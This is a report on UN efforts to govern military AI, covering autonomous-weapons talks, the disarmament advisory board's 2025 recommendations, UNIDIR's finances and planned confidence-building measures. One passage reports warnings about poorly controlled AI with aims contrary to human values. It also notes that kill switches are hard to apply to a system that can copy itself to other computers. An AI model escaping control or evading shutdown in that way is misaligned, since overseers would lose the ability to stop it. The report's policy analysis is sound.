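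The United States proposed a non-binding document instead, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first part of this argument is fair, since treaties are slow to amend. But states could also weaken such a document easily, and a government that violated it would not be breaking the law.

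The conference endorsed the September elements and told the Group to turn them into a document by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The Group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, and report in 2028. Its report must recommend what legal status the document should have, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

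Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners quoted by ABC News blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The conference's final document names no objectors, but both governments had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier. The conference also could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure.

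Izumi Nakamitsu, still the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could seem disappointing given what Guterres had hoped for. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new task goes further than the old one because the Group must now write the instrument itself and can no longer avoid the question of its legal status. But the 2028 recommendation also needs consensus, and a binding protocol by then is unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

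Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 with his treaty target missed. States could try to negotiate outside the Convention, where no state would have a veto. The 1997 landmine ban came about this way, without the United States, Russia or China, and most countries have since joined it. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and the countries furthest ahead with autonomous weapons would probably stay out. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the subject out of the Convention because it feared this would deepen divisions. The case for staying weakens with each mandate that ends in another round of talks. Panama's delegate suggested that if the next mandate merely repeated the last one, the Group should meet for no more than five days.

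| Promise | What was done | What states agreed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise awareness | Reports on science and technology from 2018 onwards | The General Assembly asked for further reports |
| Exchange experience on weapons reviews | States discussed reviews in the Group's formal talks | States review weapons under their existing duties; reviews after modification remain unsettled |
| UNIDIR studies and dialogue | Research on autonomous weapons and military AI, and a forum on governing it | The promise required no agreement |
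| Responsible innovation | Workshops and a 2025 handbook for civilian AI practitioners | The promise required no agreement |
| Support measures for human control | Calls for a treaty by 2026, a report on states' views and staff support for the talks | Non-binding elements, and work until 2028 on a document of undecided legal status |

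## What did the Board conclude when it returned to the subject?

In 2025 the Board concluded that people must keep control of weapons and nuclear decisions, and that states should hold structured talks at the UN on the military uses of AI. It had spent two years on the subject at Guterres's request, looking ahead to 2045, the UN's hundredth anniversary. Most of its 17 recommendations are broad. Fourteen of the 17 are for governments, which do not have to follow them. UN bodies have since done more on military AI, though it is hard to trace much of this to the Board.

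### The futures wheel

Guterres wanted the members to identify trends in science and technology, trace their knock-on effects on weapons and conflict, and propose ways to govern them. They held four three-day meetings under Shorna-Kay Richards, Jamaica's ambassador to Japan. According to the United Nations interim report of July 2024, UNIDIR and the Office for Disarmament Affairs chose the method, a "futures wheel". A group writes one change at the centre, puts its direct effects, both good and bad, around it, and adds the effects of those effects in further rings.

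The members' fears about nuclear weapons make a useful example. This chain follows their reasoning, with invented details:

1. A nuclear-armed state adds AI to the system that warns of missile attacks and passes on launch orders.
2. The software interprets radar data and proposes a response within seconds.
3. A rival fears losing its missiles before its leaders can decide anything, so it automates too.
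4. Leaders on both sides now have less time to check a warning.
5. In a crisis, one of them takes a false alarm for an attack and fires first.

The same starting point could also lead to a better outcome. Anton Khlopkov, a member who directs a security institute in Moscow, said that AI could improve early warning. If software can rule out a false alarm quickly, leaders may gain time instead of losing it. A futures wheel displays both outcomes but cannot show which is more likely, and the Board published no probabilities. The method helps reveal effects that people miss when they discuss one weapon at a time, but its results depend heavily on who takes part.

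The outside briefers included the AI researcher Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and two law professors who sat on an international commission on military AI. Officials who work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties also spoke. The UN's final report of July 2025 lists nobody from an AI company or an armed force. This gap is odd because the Board's members thought private companies were largely driving the technology.

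### Autonomous weapons and trust in machines

The Board called fully autonomous weapons a significant risk to international peace and saw a "pressing need" for guardrails. It recalled that Guterres wanted a ban but did not call for one itself. The members accepted that greater autonomy might make threat detection faster and targeting more precise. Like Guterres in 2018, they feared that such weapons would make wars easier to start, and they added that the wars might also be harder to end.

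In 2024 the Board again discussed human control, and how it might change as people come to depend on machines. An operator who sees the battlefield only through a machine's data may become less willing and less able to take responsibility for a decision. Zeng warned the Board that having a human in control does not guarantee a good outcome, because the human may have too much to take in. An officer who must decide on forty targets an hour has ninety seconds for each and, though formally in control, will probably approve most of what the machine suggests.

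The Board worried about the same habit in whole armed forces. Members questioned the assumption that new technology is a "panacea" for military problems. Governments that believe this may race each other to buy and use systems before anyone has tested them properly. The warning seems sound, and it applies as much to software that only gives advice as to weapons that fire by themselves.

### Nuclear command and artificial general intelligence

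The members were "alarmed" at the idea of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. They feared that it would shorten decision times, that an enemy might corrupt the data a system relies on, and that commanders might act on outputs nobody could explain. They concluded that human involvement and control in nuclear decisions remain essential for as long as nuclear weapons exist. "Involvement" is a weak word, since a president with four minutes and a single machine recommendation is still involved. The Board did not say how much time or independent information a leader should have.

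Members disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or surpass people in most kinds of thinking. In 2024 Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, called it a pivotal concern because nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to predict the other. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of UN peacekeeping, thought it was "still a long way off" and worried more about the concentration of technological power in a few states and companies. Some members thought shared fear of it might push governments to cooperate.

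By 2025 the Board was describing the risks as unpredictable and "potentially existential". It warned that a system that was poorly controlled or had aims contrary to human values could cause large-scale harm, for instance by disrupting critical infrastructure. It suggested that the UN bring scientists and companies together to explore safeguards, including "kill switches", before the technology became widespread.

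The Board did not discuss who should hold a kill switch, which shuts a system down, or how it would work on a system that can copy itself to other computers. Armed forces would have reason to resist one, since an enemy who found the switch could disable their systems during a battle. The Board expected that talks "would become necessary" at some point before 2045, but AI has since advanced so quickly that waiting now looks unwise.

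### The five pathways

The Board sorted its recommendations into five "pathways to action":

| Pathway | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Apply and strengthen international law | Obey existing law, carry out weapons reviews and share lessons from them, consider new rules where there are gaps |
| Assess opportunities and risks | Invest in technology that helps disarmament, agree on categories of risk |
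| Use existing forums | Discuss military AI in the First Committee, draft guiding principles in the Disarmament Commission, bring scientific advisers together |
| Help states prepare | Share knowledge, train officials, fund a UNIDIR database of good practice |
| Involve companies, researchers and the public | Consider a summit before 2030, encourage company codes of conduct, have the Board return to the subject |

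The proposal for talks in the First Committee is probably the most useful. In July 2024 the UN had no dedicated discussion of military AI. The Group of Governmental Experts covers only autonomous weapons, whereas the First Committee can discuss military AI as a whole, and no single state can block it from doing so.

Shared risk categories would give such talks some structure, because governments would be discussing the same list. The interim report describes a matrix that would sort technologies by their technical characteristics, risks and existing rules, to help states decide whether to monitor, regulate or prohibit them. A program that plans routes for supply lorries might need only monitoring, while one that could launch a nuclear missile might be prohibited. Governments would argue most about the systems in between.

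The Board asked states to carry out weapons reviews and encouraged them to share their policies and lessons. It also suggested that states could define technologies by their intended purpose when tackling malicious uses at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach, covering any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if it is not on a list. This works well for new inventions but is harder to apply to software, because the same image-recognition model can find tumours or tanks, and an inspector may not be able to tell what its owner intends.

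The Board asked the Secretary-General to hold regular meetings of the people who chair the scientific advisory bodies of different disarmament treaties. This is a modest but good idea. AI that helps design new molecules, for example, concerns experts on both chemical and biological weapons, who work under separate treaties. The meetings would cost little and require no new treaty.

The summit proposal became less ambitious during the study. In 2024 members discussed a high-level gathering that would build support for a global compact on emerging technologies and security. They also considered a joint statement by the five permanent members of the Security Council. The final text only encourages the Secretary-General "to consider" a summit before 2030, and it mentions neither the compact nor the statement.

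The Board considered a permanent UN body to monitor scientific and technological developments that affect peace and security, but decided that the idea needed more discussion. Such a body could follow AI continuously, whereas the Board meets for about six days a year and changes its topic. The new body would need money and a mandate, and the Board did not say where either would come from.

### What changed from 2018

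The biggest change is who has to act. The 2018 actions were for Guterres and UN offices to carry out, but only three of the Board's recommendations are mainly for the Secretary-General: holding the scientific chairs' meetings, leading dialogue and considering a summit, and asking the Board to look at military technology again.

Several of the Board's ideas also appear in the Agenda, including exchanges on weapons reviews, research by UNIDIR and work with industry. The proposal on military AI in the First Committee is new and covers AI outside weapons, which the 2018 actions left out. The Board also gave more attention to how technology can help disarmament, such as using AI to search satellite images for signs that a state is breaking a treaty.

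None of the Board's 17 recommendations continues the action on human control. The Board's guiding principles call for human control over weapons and the use of force, but the recommendations mention neither human control nor autonomous weapons. A reasonable explanation is that the Board wanted to complement existing work, and states were already negotiating over autonomous weapons elsewhere. But the recommendations do not mention nuclear command or artificial general intelligence either, and the Board had said that talks on combining AI with existing weapons were lagging. The Board therefore made no specific proposal to address some of its most serious warnings.

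### Is advice this general worth having?

Much of the list is easy to criticise. The first recommendation asks states to comply with international law, which they already have to do. Others ask them to "promote", "support" or "strengthen" things without setting a date or a measure of success. A government could ignore nearly all of these recommendations without consequence, or claim to have followed them without changing anything.

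The main arguments for the Board are its independence and the range of subjects it can discuss. Its members in 2025 included Gottemoeller, Khlopkov and a Chinese diplomat, and the Board agreed on human control over nuclear decisions even though relations between their governments were poor. It could also discuss artificial general intelligence and the combination of AI with biology, which do not fit neatly into any one treaty. Negotiators who must defend a national position find it harder to explore such subjects.

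This defence is fairly strong for the findings but weaker for the recommendations. People from rival states may only be able to agree on vague wording, but the Board could have been more exact in its recommendations to the Secretary-General, who had asked for its advice and could act on some of it alone. For instance, it could have proposed an agenda for the summit or a first meeting on artificial general intelligence in 2026.

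### Military AI at the UN since 2024

In December 2024, before the Board had finished its work, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked Guterres for a report on what military AI means for international peace and security. The proposal for First Committee talks builds on that report, A/80/78, which also came out before the Board's final report. The Board welcomed the resolution as a "timely first step" and did not claim credit for it.

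The proposal for guiding principles came late in the Disarmament Commission's 2024 to 2026 cycle, which had emerging technologies on its agenda. Only one year of the cycle remained when the Board reported. UNODA (2026) reproduces remarks made to the Commission that April, which repeated the UN's warning that technology is outpacing governance.

UNIDIR has moved faster. In the summer of 2026 it set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, and in October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers from around the world. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The funding is encouraging, although paying for research commits a government to much less than accepting a rule.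 Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The centre's other plans are clearer and include voluntary guidelines for industry and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups.

These plans resemble the Board's advice on dialogue and company codes. Geiss sits on the Board because of his post, and its members, as UNIDIR's trustees, welcomed the centre. The Board may therefore have more practical influence through the institute it oversees than through its recommendations to states. But UNIDIR might well have built the centre without the Board's advice, given the institute's earlier research.

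UNIDIR's funding limits what it can promise. According to the United Nations report on the Board's work in 2026, the UN cut its regular contribution of $786,500 to the institute by 20 per cent for 2026, and the remainder no longer covers the salaries of the director and the executive officer. The cut is small beside the $14.5 million that UNIDIR expects to spend this year, and donations had risen to $13.2 million by mid-year, from $7.8 million at the same point in 2025. But donors can stop giving, and in 2023 they earmarked 94 per cent of the institute's revenue for particular purposes. The trustees have put off asking the UN for another $1.3 million a year to pay for five core posts.

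The UN's reform and savings programme, UN80, may also affect UNIDIR's independence. In September 2025 Guterres proposed consolidating the institute into the Office for Disarmament Affairs while respecting its freedom of research, though the trustees had insisted on its autonomy that summer. In June 2026 they endorsed a gentler plan that starts with joint planning and moves to "a more integrated model" from 2028. Closer ties could help UNIDIR's research reach diplomats, but could also make it awkward for the institute to criticise the Office's work.

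### The Board's present task

For 2026 and 2027, Guterres asked the Board to study confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reassure one another about their military activities, such as giving notice of a missile test. The Board has put nuclear risks first and is also examining several other areas, including AI, cyberspace and outer space. This only partly meets the Board's own request to return to military technology.

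The Board's early ideas on AI are more concrete than many of the 2025 recommendations. They include voluntary declarations about military AI, common testing standards, and arrangements for notifying other states of incidents. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, for example, its owner could tell the neighbour at once that a fault was to blame. The Board expects such measures to remain non-binding in the near term. It has not decided whether they should deal with accidents, deliberate threats or both, or which actors they should cover. Poorer states may lack the expertise to take part. Thompson Chengeta, the Board's specialist in AI law, cautioned that minor technical gestures could not restore trust that states had lost by breaking fundamental legal rules.

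The 2026 report does not mention artificial general intelligence, an omission that is hard to justify a year after the Board called the risks potentially existential. UNIDIR's researchers did brief the trustees on agentic AI, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The Board will deliver its recommendations in June 2027, six months after Guterres leaves office. The Security Council had held ten straw polls by the end of November without agreeing on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), and some diplomats thought a caretaker might have to take over in January. The scientific chairs' meetings and the summit will depend on whoever takes the post, who will have no obligation to follow a study that Guterres commissioned. A caretaker could easily hold the meetings but would be less likely to call world leaders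 to a summit.
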